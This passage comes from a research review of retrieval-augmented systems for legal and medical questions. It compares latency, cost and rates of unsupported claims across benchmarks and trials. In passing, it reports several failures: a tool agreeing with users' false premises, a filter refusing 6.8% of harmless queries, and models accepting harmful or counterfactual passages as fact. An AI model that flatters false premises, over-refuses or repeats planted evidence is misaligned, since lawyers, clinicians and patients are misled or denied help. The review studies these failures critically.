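A model reads much faster than it writes, because it processes the tokens of a prompt together but writes its answer one token at a time. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) timed four medical systems on a single graphics processor. The system with the shortest output wrote 485 tokens per question and took 4.5 seconds, and the one with the longest wrote 923 and took 8.1. That works out to about 120 tokens a second, plus half a second for everything else. In *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law*, Cengiz (2026) added a keyword search and up to 6,000 tokens of statutes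 to a small Gemini model's task, which raised the median response time only from 0.67 to 0.73 seconds.

Embedding search takes about 50 milliseconds in both *Retriever-Free Retrieval* (2026) and *ShopEase* (2026), a customer-support system. Maharjan and Yadav put re-ranking at up to 150 milliseconds for 20 passages, or 7.5 milliseconds per passage.

The strict pipeline below re-ranks 100 candidates and checks an answer with 18 claims. One model first writes out the claims, at perhaps 25 tokens each, then a second model answers a yes/no question about each claim, all in parallel. In *Decision Models as Rerankers*, Gruber (2026) found that the slowest of 20 parallel yes/no requests typically took 1.0 second. Those requests tested whether a passage was relevant, not whether it supported a claim, but the amount of work is similar.

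| Step | Basic pipeline | Strict pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.05 s | 0.05 s |
| Re-ranking 100 candidates | none | 0.75 s |
| Reading about 5,000 tokens | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| Writing 485 tokens | 4.0 s | 4.0 s |
| Writing out 18 claims | none | 3.8 s |
| Judging the claims | none | 1.0 s |
| Total | 4.2 s | 9.7 s |

These times come from different machines, so the proportions are more reliable than the totals. Writing takes 96% of the time in the basic pipeline and 80% in the strict one, counting the list of claims. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues, 2026) found much the same on general-purpose questions, where search took at most 5% of the time and re-ranking at most 2%.

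The strict pipeline will feel slower than the total times suggest, because it has to hold back the draft until it passes its checks. A basic system can show each word as the model writes it, so the user starts reading almost at once. If the strict system's draft fails, writing and checking a new one adds almost nine seconds.

Retrieval can raise the cost of an answer much more than the response time, because providers also charge for every token a model reads. In Cengiz's test, the search and the retrieved statutes added less than a tenth to the response time but made each answer about eight times as expensive. At the November 2025 prices in *Practical RAG Evaluation* (2025), having GPT-5 read ten passages of 500 tokens cost about 0.6 cents, while scoring 100 such passages with a commercial re-ranker cost 0.25 cents.

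### Costs paid once and costs paid every time

Parsing sections, summarising documents and computing embeddings are costs per document. Re-ranking, repeated searches and claim checks are costs per question. If preparing each of *D* documents costs *a* and each of *Q* questions costs *b*:

cost per question = *b* + *D* · *a* / *Q*

Cengiz's collection holds 82,508 articles of Polish law. If a model annotated each one in advance for a tenth of a cent, the whole job would cost about $83 and add nothing to the time users wait for an answer. The cost comes to about 8 cents a question if the system answers 1,000 questions, and less than a hundredth of a cent if it answers a million.

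Some of this work has to be repeated when the law changes. An amended section needs a new summary. A method like StrucChunk copies summaries of cross-referenced sections into passages, so every passage that includes the old summary needs updating too.

Stored summaries can also add to the time each question takes. In *Iterative Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) had a model summarise about 350,000 pages of medical papers in advance. For each search, their system, MedVRAG, has another model read 2,000 of those summaries to choose the best pages. This takes 3.8 seconds, while the embedding search before it takes less than 0.03 seconds.

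### What a point costs in law

Cengiz asked 300 questions from Polish bar entrance exams and reported time, price and citation accuracy together. A citation counted as accurate if the first article the model cited was the one in the official answer key. This does not measure whether the article supports everything in the answer.

| Search method | Median time | Cost per 100 questions | Right article ranked first | Right article cited |
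|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 s | $0.014 | n/a | 47.0% |
| Keyword | 0.73 s | $0.118 | 61.7% | 66.0% |
| Hybrid | 0.83 s | $0.114 | 61.7% | 67.7% |
| Hybrid with stored annotations | 0.82 s | $0.108 | 51.9% | 70.3% |
| Annotations, question analysis and re-ranking by a language model | 7.8 s | $0.230 | 72.3% | 67.3% |

Adding keyword search raised citation accuracy by 19 points, took 0.06 seconds longer and cost a tenth of a cent more. The most elaborate method took seven seconds longer than plain hybrid search and cost twice as much. It ranked the right article first more often, but the model did not cite that article any more often. The model read ten articles in every case, so the right one had to be among them, but its rank did not matter.

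The annotated hybrid method did best partly because it favours articles from the act named in the question, and every exam question named one. Poor retrieval can be worse than no retrieval. When the model received random articles from the right act, it cited the right article only 37.7% of the time.

A small re-ranker can add much less delay for the same gain in faithfulness. The one that Elganayni and Saleh trained on European human rights cases took about 0.02 seconds for each point of citation faithfulness it added to Mistral's answers.

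Search agents cost far more. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 413 questions written by practising US lawyers. The models answered with tools to search the web and case law, and also once without tools. An answer counted as correct only if it met every criterion in the lawyers' marking scheme and all its citations checked out.

| Model | Correct with tools | Correct without tools | Cost per question with tools | Cents per point gained |
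|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.9% | 8.7% | $2.97 | 8.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0% | 6.8% | $7.34 | 22.1 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 29.8% | 2.9% | $0.36 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12.6% | 2.2% | $1.90 | 18.3 |

The last column ignores the cost of the answers without tools, so it is slightly too high. A point is one more correct answer per 100 questions, so 8.7 cents a point works out to $8.70 for each additional correct answer. Choosing Claude Opus 4.8 over MiniMax-M3 costs about $20 for each additional correct answer, which is small compared with a lawyer's hourly rate. But spending more did not reliably improve accuracy. GPT-5.5 cost more than twice as much as Claude Opus 4.8 and did slightly worse, and Kimi K2.6 made 112 tool calls per question but got 15.5% right. All 13 models date from February to June 2026.

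Yuan and Wang (2025), in *L-MARS*, report a gain in citation quality but not the time or money it required. In their system, a judge model checks after each search whether the evidence is sufficient, with a limit of three searches. On 100 bar exam questions, this raised a strict citation score from 0.13 to 0.25 (out of 1) and cut the share of claims with no citation from 34% to 13%. On 50 questions about recent law, a single search scored 0.75 and extra rounds brought no improvement. A model assigned the scores, and its agreement with a human checker fell below the level the researchers had set in advance.

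No published legal study seems to report both the seconds that a claim-by-claim check adds and the unsupported claims that it removes.

### What a point costs in medicine

Chen, Zhang and Cai come closest to such a pairing. They measured the share of claims that had no citation or had citations that did not support them. The rate was 17.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model with standard retrieval, 14.9% for MedRAG, an earlier medical method, and 4.7% for their own system, MedAgent-R1. They trained MedAgent-R1 with a reward that gave no credit for a correct answer if any claim lacked support.

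The other studies measure accuracy, mostly on exam questions. *Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain* (Li and Zhu, 2026) compared a full retrieval pipeline with no retrieval on three general and medical tasks, using the 2023 model Llama 2. *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) timed step-by-step reasoning without retrieval. MedVRAG and *MedAstra* (2026), which takes spoken questions, both search in several rounds.

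| Added step | Extra time per question | Gain in points | Seconds per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedRAG instead of standard retrieval | 0.3 s | 2.8 (fewer unsupported claims) | 0.1 |
| MedAgent-R1 instead of standard retrieval | 3.6 s | 13.0 (fewer unsupported claims) | 0.3 |
| Retrieval pipeline, Llama 2 | 3.5 s | 9.7 (average task score) | 0.4 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 2.4 s | 4.2 (accuracy) | 0.6 |
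| MedVRAG, up to three rounds instead of one | 8.3 s | 2.5 (accuracy) | 3.3 |
| *MedAstra*, third round | 0.8 s | 0.2 (accuracy) | 3.9 |

The MedVRAG time is an estimate based on its 15.9 seconds per round and the share of questions that needed more than one round. The *MedAstra* timings are less certain because nobody recorded the hardware used for them.

Extra time did not by itself make answers more faithful. Search-R1, an agent trained only to reach correct answers, took 7.3 seconds, almost as long as MedAgent-R1, and 25.2% of its claims lacked support. The difference in faithfulness between the two probably comes mostly from training, which is also done only once. The main training stage for MedAgent-R1 took about 55 hours on eight graphics processors.

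The benefit of additional search rounds falls quickly. On one exam, MedVRAG's second round corrected 7.6% of the errors left after the first, and the third corrected only about 2.5%. Stopping after two rounds would cut the longest wait from 48 seconds to 32, but it would shorten the average by only about two seconds because few questions reach a third round.

### Reading the whole document

A system can avoid many retrieval errors by giving the model a whole document, which keeps every rule together with its exceptions. The average merger agreement in LegalBench-RAG is roughly 88,000 tokens long. At GPT-5's November 2025 price, reading it costs 11 cents a question, about 18 times as much as reading ten passages.

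The delay varies widely between models. Gruber timed decision models, which return probabilities for fixed options and write no text, so they spend nearly all of their time processing the input. On an input of about 160,000 tokens, Google's Gemini Decision 1 took 1.6 seconds and Perplexity Decider v1.2 took 7.1 seconds. Both took well under a second for 100 short passages.

Exact citation is harder when the model works from a whole document. A link to a 100-page contract doesn't help a reader much, so the software has to label every section and the model has to pick the right label from hundreds. In one of Gruber's tests on scientific claims, a model called Drex Max v1.1 scored 0.79 out of 1 for ranking when it judged passages one at a time, but 0.53 when it chose among 100 labelled passages in a single request. Perplexity's model scored about 0.80 and 0.79, so not every model has this weakness.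 Long prompts also made some models in Roig's study invent far more answers. No legal or medical study seems to have compared the accuracy of citations from whole documents and from passages.

If the model quotes the words it relies on, the system can use ordinary text search to find the quotation in the document and link to its exact place, at almost no cost.

### Making strict checks cheaper

Many providers charge less for text they have recently processed and kept in a cache. With a 90% discount, rereading the same merger agreement for each further question would cost about one cent instead of 11. The discount helps a lawyer who asks twenty questions about one contract, but not a clinician whose questions each need a different drug label.

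Caching finished answers saves more but is riskier. Some caches reuse an answer when the new question's embedding is similar to an earlier question's. A question about gabapentin at a creatinine clearance of 40 mL/min closely resembles one at 25 mL/min, which needs a different dose, so such a cache could return the wrong dose. A safer cache requires an exact match on the drug, the patient's values and the label version, and discards the answer when the label changes.

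Halving the pool of candidates roughly halves the time and cost of re-ranking, but risks losing the right passage. A cheaper re-ranker may save money without that risk. Across 35 test sets, Perplexity Decider v1.2 ranked passages as well as Cohere Rerank 4 Pro, a leading commercial re-ranker, for $1.27 per 1,000 questions instead of $5.05. Some competing models rejected harmless text. Google's filter, for example, blocked 6.8% of the queries to Gemini Decision 1, which would be a serious problem for a system that handles criminal cases.

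Adding retrieval steps does not always improve results. In *ShopEase*, both configurations with a re-ranker were slower and less accurate than embedding search alone. In *AutoRAGBench* (2026), a test on general subjects, the system with the slowest retrieval, at 2.0 seconds, scored below several faster ones.

The largest saving may come from checking only risky answers claim by claim. The checker in the earlier example, which catches 80% of errors, would find eight of the 10 errors in 100 answers if it checked them all. A simple rule might instead select any answer with a dose, a deadline or a statement of what a court held. If the rule selects 20 answers that contain seven of the errors, checking those catches between five and six, at a fifth of the cost. Checking that a cited source exists and that a quotation is exact costs little enough to do for every answer.

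Li and Zhu use a small classifier to decide whether each question needs a search, which cut the average time from 20.7 to 14.3 seconds and slightly raised the score. The classifier was right only about 64% of the time, while predicting "no search needed" for every question would have been right 82% of the time. In law and medicine, the search is the wrong step to skip, because an answer from the model's memory has no source for the reader to check.

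### The reader's time

After the software produces an answer, the reader still has to check the sources. If the answer cites *k* sources and each takes *v* seconds to check, this adds *k* · *v* seconds to the wait.

At the bedside, a short answer helps with both. A gabapentin dose with its label version might take 60 tokens and contain three claims. By the model above, the strict pipeline would write and check that answer in about 3 seconds, less than the basic pipeline needs for a long one. The clinician might need another 15 seconds to check a single link to the right row of the dosing table. Checking five links to whole documents, at 30 seconds each, would take two and a half minutes.

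Work that can run overnight can use much slower methods. Cengiz considers the elaborate Polish system too slow for interactive use, since one answer in 20 took 14 seconds or more, but sees no problem with that delay in batch work. In *MedProbeBench* (2026), OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research took about six minutes to write a medical guideline. The legal agents that Drozdov and colleagues tested finished 95% of their runs within about 50 minutes.

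A lawyer's time spent checking citations costs far more than running the system. Claude Opus 4.8 cited 8.6 authorities per answer on average. If each takes five minutes to read and the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, checking them costs $215, while running the agent costs $2.97. An automatic check can remove a bad authority before the lawyer spends $25 reading it, but it cannot replace the reading, because courts expect lawyers to read what they cite. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost 51 cents less per question than Opus but cited 2.2 more authorities, which would add $55 of reading at the same rates.

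## Do these systems make fewer unsupported claims in law?

The cleanest test would give one model the same legal questions with and without retrieved documents, and have lawyers check both sets of answers against the law. Magesh and colleagues came fairly close in spring 2024 with the first preregistered test of commercial legal research tools. They filed their questions with a public registry beforehand, so they could not later keep only those that made the tools look bad.

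### Commercial tools in spring 2024

Of the 202 questions, 80 were general questions of law, 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction or date, 30 asked for simple facts such as the author of an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers gave them to three retrieval-based tools and to GPT-4, which had no documents to draw on. The last column of the table excludes incomplete answers.

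| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

GPT-4 hallucinated on a larger share of questions than any of the three tools, partly because the tools answered fewer of them. Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers, not cases or statutes, which explains most of its incomplete answers. When Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw's tool did answer, they were not significantly more reliable than GPT-4.

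The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval. The vendors publish little about their models and prompts, and the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary". That instruction probably reduced GPT-4's refusals and so raised its hallucination rate. Westlaw's tool is the closest match, since it appears to run on GPT-4.

The tools handled false premises fairly well. One question assumed that a six-year time limit applied to certain claims by dismissed whistleblowers, a point that had once reached the Supreme Court. Lexis+ AI explained that the premise was mistaken and cited the section that Congress had since amended. This is the same trap as *TRW v. Andrews*, and the tool avoided it. (The graders were a little generous here. On false-premise questions, they also accepted a reply that no relevant source existed.)

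Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions, so the 17% and 33% figures don't estimate how often the tools answer a lawyer's everyday questions badly. But the tools did only slightly better on general questions of law than on questions about a specific place or time. The figures are also old. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the test, and the results may not apply to it.

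Thomson Reuters turned down three requests for access to Westlaw's tool and granted it only after the researchers had published their first results. The researchers declare no conflicts of interest, but note that one of them, Christopher Manning, advises several companies that work on language models.

### Why the tools went wrong

Lexis+ AI wrote that a Missouri law makes camping on state land without permission a misdemeanour, and cited *Byrd v. State*, the decision in which the Missouri Supreme Court struck that law down. Strictly, an answer is misgrounded only if it is otherwise correct, and this one presents a void law as valid. But as in a misgrounded answer, the cited source does not support the claim. Because the case is real and the opinion describes the law, a reader who clicked the link and skimmed the facts of the case could easily miss the problem.

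The three tools show which documents they retrieved but not which parts the model received. Magesh and colleagues compared each hallucinated answer with those documents and identified one or more likely causes.

| Contributing cause | Example | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | A source on "moral turpitude" for a question on the "moral wrong doctrine" | 47% | 20% | 34% |
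| A source that does not apply | A tax court deadline for a question on a bankruptcy deadline | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | A defendant's announcement presented as the court's ruling | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with the user's mistake | Accepting a false premise | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Poor retrieval therefore contributed to 40 to 50% of hallucinated answers only in Lexis+ AI. Westlaw's tool produced about half of the hallucinated answers, and poor retrieval was rarely a cause. When the tools are weighted by their number of hallucinated answers, poor retrieval contributed to about 30% of these answers and reasoning errors to about 50%.

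In numerous answers, Westlaw's tool also repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. One answer stated an exception that appeared only in a Missouri decision, which the state's supreme court had overruled on that point, and gave no citation for a lawyer to check. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool adds citations after writing the text and blocks any citation to a case that Westlaw has flagged as bad law. If so, the filter leaves the error in the answer but removes the citation that could have alerted a lawyer to it.

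### Eight systems on the GDPR and a civil code

Das and colleagues built their own systems, so they could inspect how they worked. They paired keyword search and embedding search with each of four language models and tested all eight combinations on their 317 questions about the GDPR and Luxembourg's civil code. Each model received ten passages of 600 tokens and generated answers at temperature 0. The table gives the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim. The figure in brackets is the share that the independence formula predicts from each system's rate of unsupported claims and average number of claims per answer.

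| Model | GDPR, keyword | GDPR, embedding | Civil code, keyword | Civil code, embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% (24%) | 36.2% (42%) | 8.3% (9%) | 22.0% (27%) |
| GPT-4 | 30.9% (33%) | 20.1% (19%) | 15.5% (25%) | 9.5% (13%) |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 20.1% (29%) | 21.5% (25%) | 41.1% (68%) | 13.7% (18%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5% (39%) | 48.3% (60%) | 45.8% (70%) | 32.1% (49%) |

The observed rate is below the prediction in 15 of the 16 cases, again because errors cluster. The formula is still fairly accurate for the GPT models, missing by six points or less in all but one case. It greatly overestimates the rate for the weaker models on the civil code, because their claim-level rates are high mainly due to some answers that contain many errors.

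On both texts, GPT-5 gave flawed answers more often with embedding search than with keyword search, while GPT-4 gave them less often. Shorter answers explain most of GPT-4's drop on the GDPR, since its answers went from an average of 13.5 claims to 6.9 while the share of unsupported claims stayed nearly the same (2.9% and 3.0%).

GPT-5's answers also shrank, from 17.9 claims to 9.5, but the share of unsupported claims rose from 1.5% to 5.6%, probably because the embedding search found less of what the model needed. On the GDPR, the passages from keyword search covered 86% of the claims in the reference answers, compared with 65% for embedding search. GPT-5 seems to have filled the gaps from parametric memory. According to Das and colleagues, claims that were correct but absent from the passages made up 1.6% of its output with keyword search and 8.6% with embedding search.

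The table shows that about four in ten answers from Llama and Mixtral on the civil code were flawed, but these two figures are hard to trust. The passages found by keyword search covered about 91% of the reference answer for the two GPT models but only 65% for Llama and Mixtral. Coverage should not depend on which model reads the passages, so Llama and Mixtral apparently received worse ones, which would help to explain their flawed answers. The highest rate in the study, 48.3% for Llama on the GDPR, does not have this problem, because all four models had equally good passages there. GPT-4 produced flawed answers less than half as often on the same questions.

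Das and colleagues then repeated the test with 142 questions that an outside legal expert had written by hand, half on each text.

| System | GDPR, original questions | GDPR, expert's questions | Civil code, original questions | Civil code, expert's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, keyword | 20.1% | 22.5% | 8.3% | 33.8% |
| GPT-5, embedding | 36.2% | 18.3% | 22.0% | 25.4% |
| GPT-4, keyword | 30.9% | 18.3% | 15.5% | 9.9% |
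| GPT-4, embedding | 20.1% | 4.2% | 9.5% | 8.5% |

Das and colleagues conclude that the main trends hold. Llama did remain the weakest model overall, but the result for GPT-5 reversed. Embedding search now gave GPT-5 fewer flawed answers than keyword search on both texts. GPT-5 with keyword search, which previously had the best score on the civil code, went from 8.3% to 33.8%. GPT-5 also did worse than GPT-4 in all four comparisons, and by far more than "slightly", the word Das and colleagues use.

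False premises may explain some of this. The expert's 71 GDPR questions included 26 with false premises, compared with 8 of the original 149. One of the original questions was how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, which it doesn't require. A model that answers as if the premise were true will describe a duty that doesn't exist. But GPT-5 with keyword search also did badly on the expert's ordinary questions about the civil code, where 30.8% of its answers were flawed, compared with 11.5% of GPT-4's. The search method that did best in the first table was not the best one for the second set of questions.

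### Retrieval or reasoning?

Three further studies reach different conclusions about whether most unsupported claims start with a bad search or with the model. A developer should spend the budget on search if bad searches are the main cause, but better passages will help only a little if the model is.

Butler and Butler attribute unsupported claims to retrieval. For Legal RAG Bench, published in March 2026, they ran every combination of three embedding models and two language models on their 100 Australian criminal-law questions. This full factorial design can separate the effect of each model from that of a pairing that happens to work well. In the table, "supported" means that the retrieved passages supported the answer, whether or not they were the right passages.

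| Embedding model | Right passage found | Correct, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Correct, GPT-5.2 | Supported, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Supported, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kanon 2 | 86% | 95% | 93% | 95% | 97% |
| OpenAI | 52% | 77% | 76% | 96% | 87% |
| Google | 53% | 75% | 73% | 92% | 82% |

Switching from Kanon 2 to another embedding model lowered correctness by 17 to 20 points. Switching language models changed it by two points at most, which was not statistically significant. Butler and Butler conclude that retrieval failures cause most hallucinations in legal RAG systems.

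Butler and Butler's figures support that conclusion for GPT-5.2 but not for Gemini. Across the three embedding models, GPT-5.2 gave 34 unsupported answers and Gemini gave 17. If the other two embedding models had matched Kanon 2, the totals would have been 9 and 15. Better search would have prevented about three quarters of GPT-5.2's unsupported answers but few of Gemini's. GPT-5.2 seems to invent more when the passages are poor, as they suggest, so the cause is partly the search and partly how the model handles poor passages.

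Butler and Butler disclose that their company, Isaacus, makes Kanon 2 and paid for the benchmark. The deliberately different wording of the questions also favours a strong embedding model, and Butler and Butler did not test keyword search. GPT-5.2 graded all the answers, including its own.

The Canadian benchmark, CanLegalRAGBench (2026), includes a more direct test. Zhao and colleagues had three models answer all the questions twice, first using the results of an ordinary search, then using a search limited to the court decisions behind the experts' answers. The second search could not return the wrong case, but it could still return the wrong passage from the right case.

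| Model | Unsupported claims, ordinary search | Unsupported claims, right decisions | Claims matching the expert's answer, ordinary search | Claims matching the expert's answer, right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.4% | 21.6% | 43.3% | 58.1% |
| Gemma 4 | 25.5% | 20.2% | 49.1% | 62.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 29.0% | 25.1% | 42.0% | 57.9% |

When the model had the right decisions, its answers agreed with the experts 14 to 16 points more often, but the share of unsupported claims fell by only two to five points and stayed above 20%. This evidence suggests that most unsupported claims come from the model and would remain even with a much better search.

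Many of those claims were harmless, however. The researchers examined about 25 unsupported claims from answers Gemini gave using ordinary search. They judged that 60% were fair conclusions drawn from several passages, but worded too differently from the originals for the automatic judge to count them as supported. The other 40% were inventions or errors. In a similar sample from Gemma when it was given the right decisions, 58% were real errors, including misapplied legal tests, rules credited to the wrong document, and "may not" confused with "shall not". Zhao and colleagues estimate that the true rate of hallucinated claims is between 8% and 29%.

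Even if only 8% of claims were wrong, few answers as long as these models wrote would be free of errors. Gemma averaged about 6,000 characters per answer and Qwen nearly 15,000, which is several pages. If an answer contains 30 claims and each has an 8% chance of being wrong, the independence formula gives a 92% chance of at least one error. Clustering of errors would lower that figure, but probably not enough for a lawyer to accept the answers without checking.

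This work also has commercial ties to Caseway, a legal AI company that was a partner in the research grants, and to Google and Isaacus, which donated credits for their models. None of the three had an obvious stake in whether errors came from retrieval or reasoning.

Kim and Lee (2025), in *Where Does Legal AI Fail?*, attribute errors to how the model interprets the law, at least for GPT-4o. Their publicly funded study at KAIST, a South Korean university, used 1,039 questions that citizens had sent to the Ministry of Economy and Finance, along with the ministry's replies. They tested all 12 combinations of three search methods, two versions of a re-ranker and two language models. They also ran both models without retrieval to compare each one with and without documents, which the commercial test did not do.

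| Verdict | GPT-4o, no retrieval | GPT-4o, with retrieval | EXAONE 3.5, no retrieval | EXAONE 3.5, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10.4% | 12.5–13.8% | 9.5% | 11.3–14.4% |
| Incorrect | 48.5% | 41.2–43.4% | 58.6% | 24.2–28.0% |
| Inconclusive | 41.1% | 43.2–46.3% | 31.9% | 60.0–61.5% |

GPT-4o also judged the answers. It compared each one with the ministry's answer twice, reversing the order the second time, and an answer counted as inconclusive if the two verdicts differed. Retrieval clearly reduced definite errors, especially for EXAONE, a Korean model, but it produced very few additional correct answers. Most of EXAONE's errors became inconclusive answers instead.

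The judge classified about 72% of the causes of GPT-4o's errors as misinterpretation of the law and 27% as incorrect retrieval. This split is unreliable because the judge was given only the question and the two answers, not the retrieved passages, so it could not distinguish misinterpreting the right provision from never receiving it. The models must often have lacked the right provision, because for more than half of the questions, none of the three search methods found a single relevant provision among its top 200 results, and the models received only 20.

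Kim and Lee also argue that finding more of the relevant law can make answers worse, but their evidence is thin. Higher recall was associated with significantly fewer correct answers in only two of the 12 combinations. Every model received 20 passages in every combination, so the experiment didn't vary how much text a model had to read. Their result on ranking is more convincing. For GPT-4o, all six combinations gave significantly fewer incorrect answers when the relevant provisions ranked near the top, which is hard to reconcile with the view that retrieval is a minor cause.

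Legal RAG Bench and CanLegalRAGBench disagree about whether retrieval or the model causes most errors, but much of the disagreement comes from what each team counts as an error. Their numbers are quite similar. In both, better retrieval improves correctness by roughly 14 to 20 points and support from the passages by much less. That makes sense, because an answer that faithfully repeats the wrong passage is incorrect but fully supported. Similarly, in the EU law experiment, hybrid search found far more of the right acts but did not reduce ungrounded citations. Source fidelity requires an answer both to state the right law and to stay within its sources. Retrieval seems to mostly determine the first, and the model the second.

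### Trials with law students

All of these tests grade the software's output, but a client receives work that a lawyer has written with its help. That work may be better than the output if the lawyer catches the errors, or worse if the lawyer relies on them.

Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, ran the first randomised trial of AI assistance in legal analysis. They had law students complete realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4, which had no retrieval, and graded the work without knowing who had used GPT-4. The model made the students much faster but improved the quality of their legal analysis only slightly and unevenly.

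*AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), a later trial, added a retrieval-based tool, Vincent AI from the legal publisher vLex. According to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025), 127 students at the Universities of Michigan and Minnesota each did six tasks, such as writing to a client, drafting a contract and analysing a complaint. Each student did two tasks with Vincent, two with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview and two with no AI, assigned at random, which makes about 250 pieces of work under each condition.

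Both tools significantly improved the quality of the work. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) quotes the researchers as calling this the first empirical evidence that AI tools do so consistently across realistic legal assignments. Since o1-preview improved quality without retrieval, the gain alone is not evidence that retrieval helps.

According to vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025), students using Vincent produced far fewer hallucinations than students using o1-preview, and fewer than students working without AI. This is a vendor's summary, since vLex sells Vincent. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of retrieval, because Vincent and o1-preview are separate products with different prompts and interfaces. Still, it is a randomised comparison of finished legal work, which none of the benchmarks offer.

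Neither trial shows how long proper checking takes. Zhao and colleagues cite the 2024 trial as showing that AI tools may improve quality but do not raise productivity, which is nearly the opposite of what Choi and colleagues found. The times recorded for Zhao and colleagues' own annotators, mostly law students, are more informative. The annotators needed two to three hours to research and answer a batch of eight questions, or about 15 to 23 minutes each, but more than an hour per question to judge the documents the AI systems had retrieved. They were reviewing results from three systems at once, so a lawyer checking a single answer would have much less to read.

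## Do these systems make fewer unsupported claims in medicine?

Medicine has something close to a clean test of retrieval, which law still lacks. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) gave two models the same questions with and without retrieved documents. People with medical training then graded the answers without knowing which ones used retrieved documents.

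### The same questions with and without documents

Half of the 200 questions came from patients using an online consultation service, and half were clinical cases in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B each answered every question once with retrieval and once without, for 800 answers in total. For the retrieval version, an embedding model trained on PubMed searches selected the top 16 results from about 55 million articles and passages in PubMed, Wikipedia, textbooks and clinical guidelines, and the answering model received those results. Kim and colleagues surveyed 35 published medical systems before choosing this design, so the design is fairly typical.

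Each question had a list of essential facts, nearly ten on average, that an adequate answer had to contain. Doctors wrote the lists for the patients' questions, and GPT-4o extracted the lists for the exam questions from experts' explanations. Nine medical students judged whether each passage supported each essential fact, and traced the models' references back to the passages. Nine residents and clinical fellows judged whether each statement in an answer was true and whether the answer covered the essential facts. Together, the two groups made 80,482 judgements.

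Only 21.8% of the retrieved passages supported even one essential fact, and for 31% of the questions none of the 16 passages did. Together, the passages covered 53.6% of the essential facts for patients' questions but only 27.8% for exam questions. An exam case describes symptoms and leaves the diagnosis to the reader, so the relevant passage may not resemble the question. Retrieval could also fail on patients' questions. A search on whether poison ivy is contagious returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used them in its answer.

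| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fully factual answers, no retrieval | 68.0% | 39.5% |
| Fully factual answers, with retrieval | 62.0% | 38.5% |
| Change in the share of factual statements | −1.6 points | −1.9 points |
| Change in the share of fully complete answers | −2.5 points | −2.0 points |
| Change in the share of essential facts covered | −0.3 points | −5.3 points |

Retrieval made the answers slightly worse on every measure. Answers averaged about 20 statements, so a small rise in errors per statement can add an error to a fair number of answers. But the fall from 68% to 62% amounts to 12 answers out of 200, and graders agreed only moderately on what was factual (Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.51). The harm could therefore be partly due to chance, though a large benefit would probably have shown up in these results.

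### Do bad passages cause the errors?

Statements that cited a relevant passage were more often factual than those that cited an irrelevant one. The rates were 94.0% and 85.3% for Llama, and 97.1% and 95.2% for GPT-4o.

This association may overstate the effect of the passages, because they were not assigned at random and an easy question may produce both better search results and more accurate statements. The definitions also make the association more likely, since a "relevant" passage is one that supports a fact from the expert's answer, and the graders used that same answer to decide whether a statement was factual.

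One of the errors suggests how an irrelevant passage can mislead. GPT-4o called 400 milligrams the safest single dose of ibuprofen. It cited a study that used that dose to measure how the body processes the drug, not whether the dose was safe.

A second comparison in the study is more reliable because it checks the answers with and without retrieval for the same essential facts. The table shows the share of those facts that each set of answers covered.

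| Evidence for the fact | GPT-4o, without → with retrieval | Llama 3.1 8B, without → with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 63.7% → 66.8% | 51.9% → 57.1% |
| Retrieved but not cited | 63.2% → 58.8% | 52.0% → 50.7% |
| Not retrieved | 58.1% → 56.4% | 46.7% → 39.4% |

The last row is the most informative. The search ran before the model wrote anything, so whether it found the evidence cannot depend on the answer. When it missed, Llama left out facts that it had supplied correctly from memory when it had no documents. (The first two rows are harder to interpret, since a model that mentions a fact is more likely to cite a passage about it.)

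Other researchers have deliberately changed the passages given to the models. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) compares three open models on health questions, with passages classed as helpful or harmful. On neutrally worded questions, the models were right 86–95% of the time with no passages, 91–93% with helpful ones and 58–64% with harmful ones. The helpful passages added little to what the models already knew. The test apparently had only 22 questions, but the fall in accuracy with harmful passages is probably too large to be chance. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, similarly found that models accept counterfactual medical evidence at face value even when it is dangerous or implausible, so an answer can be faithful to its source and still be unsafe.

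### What the models cited

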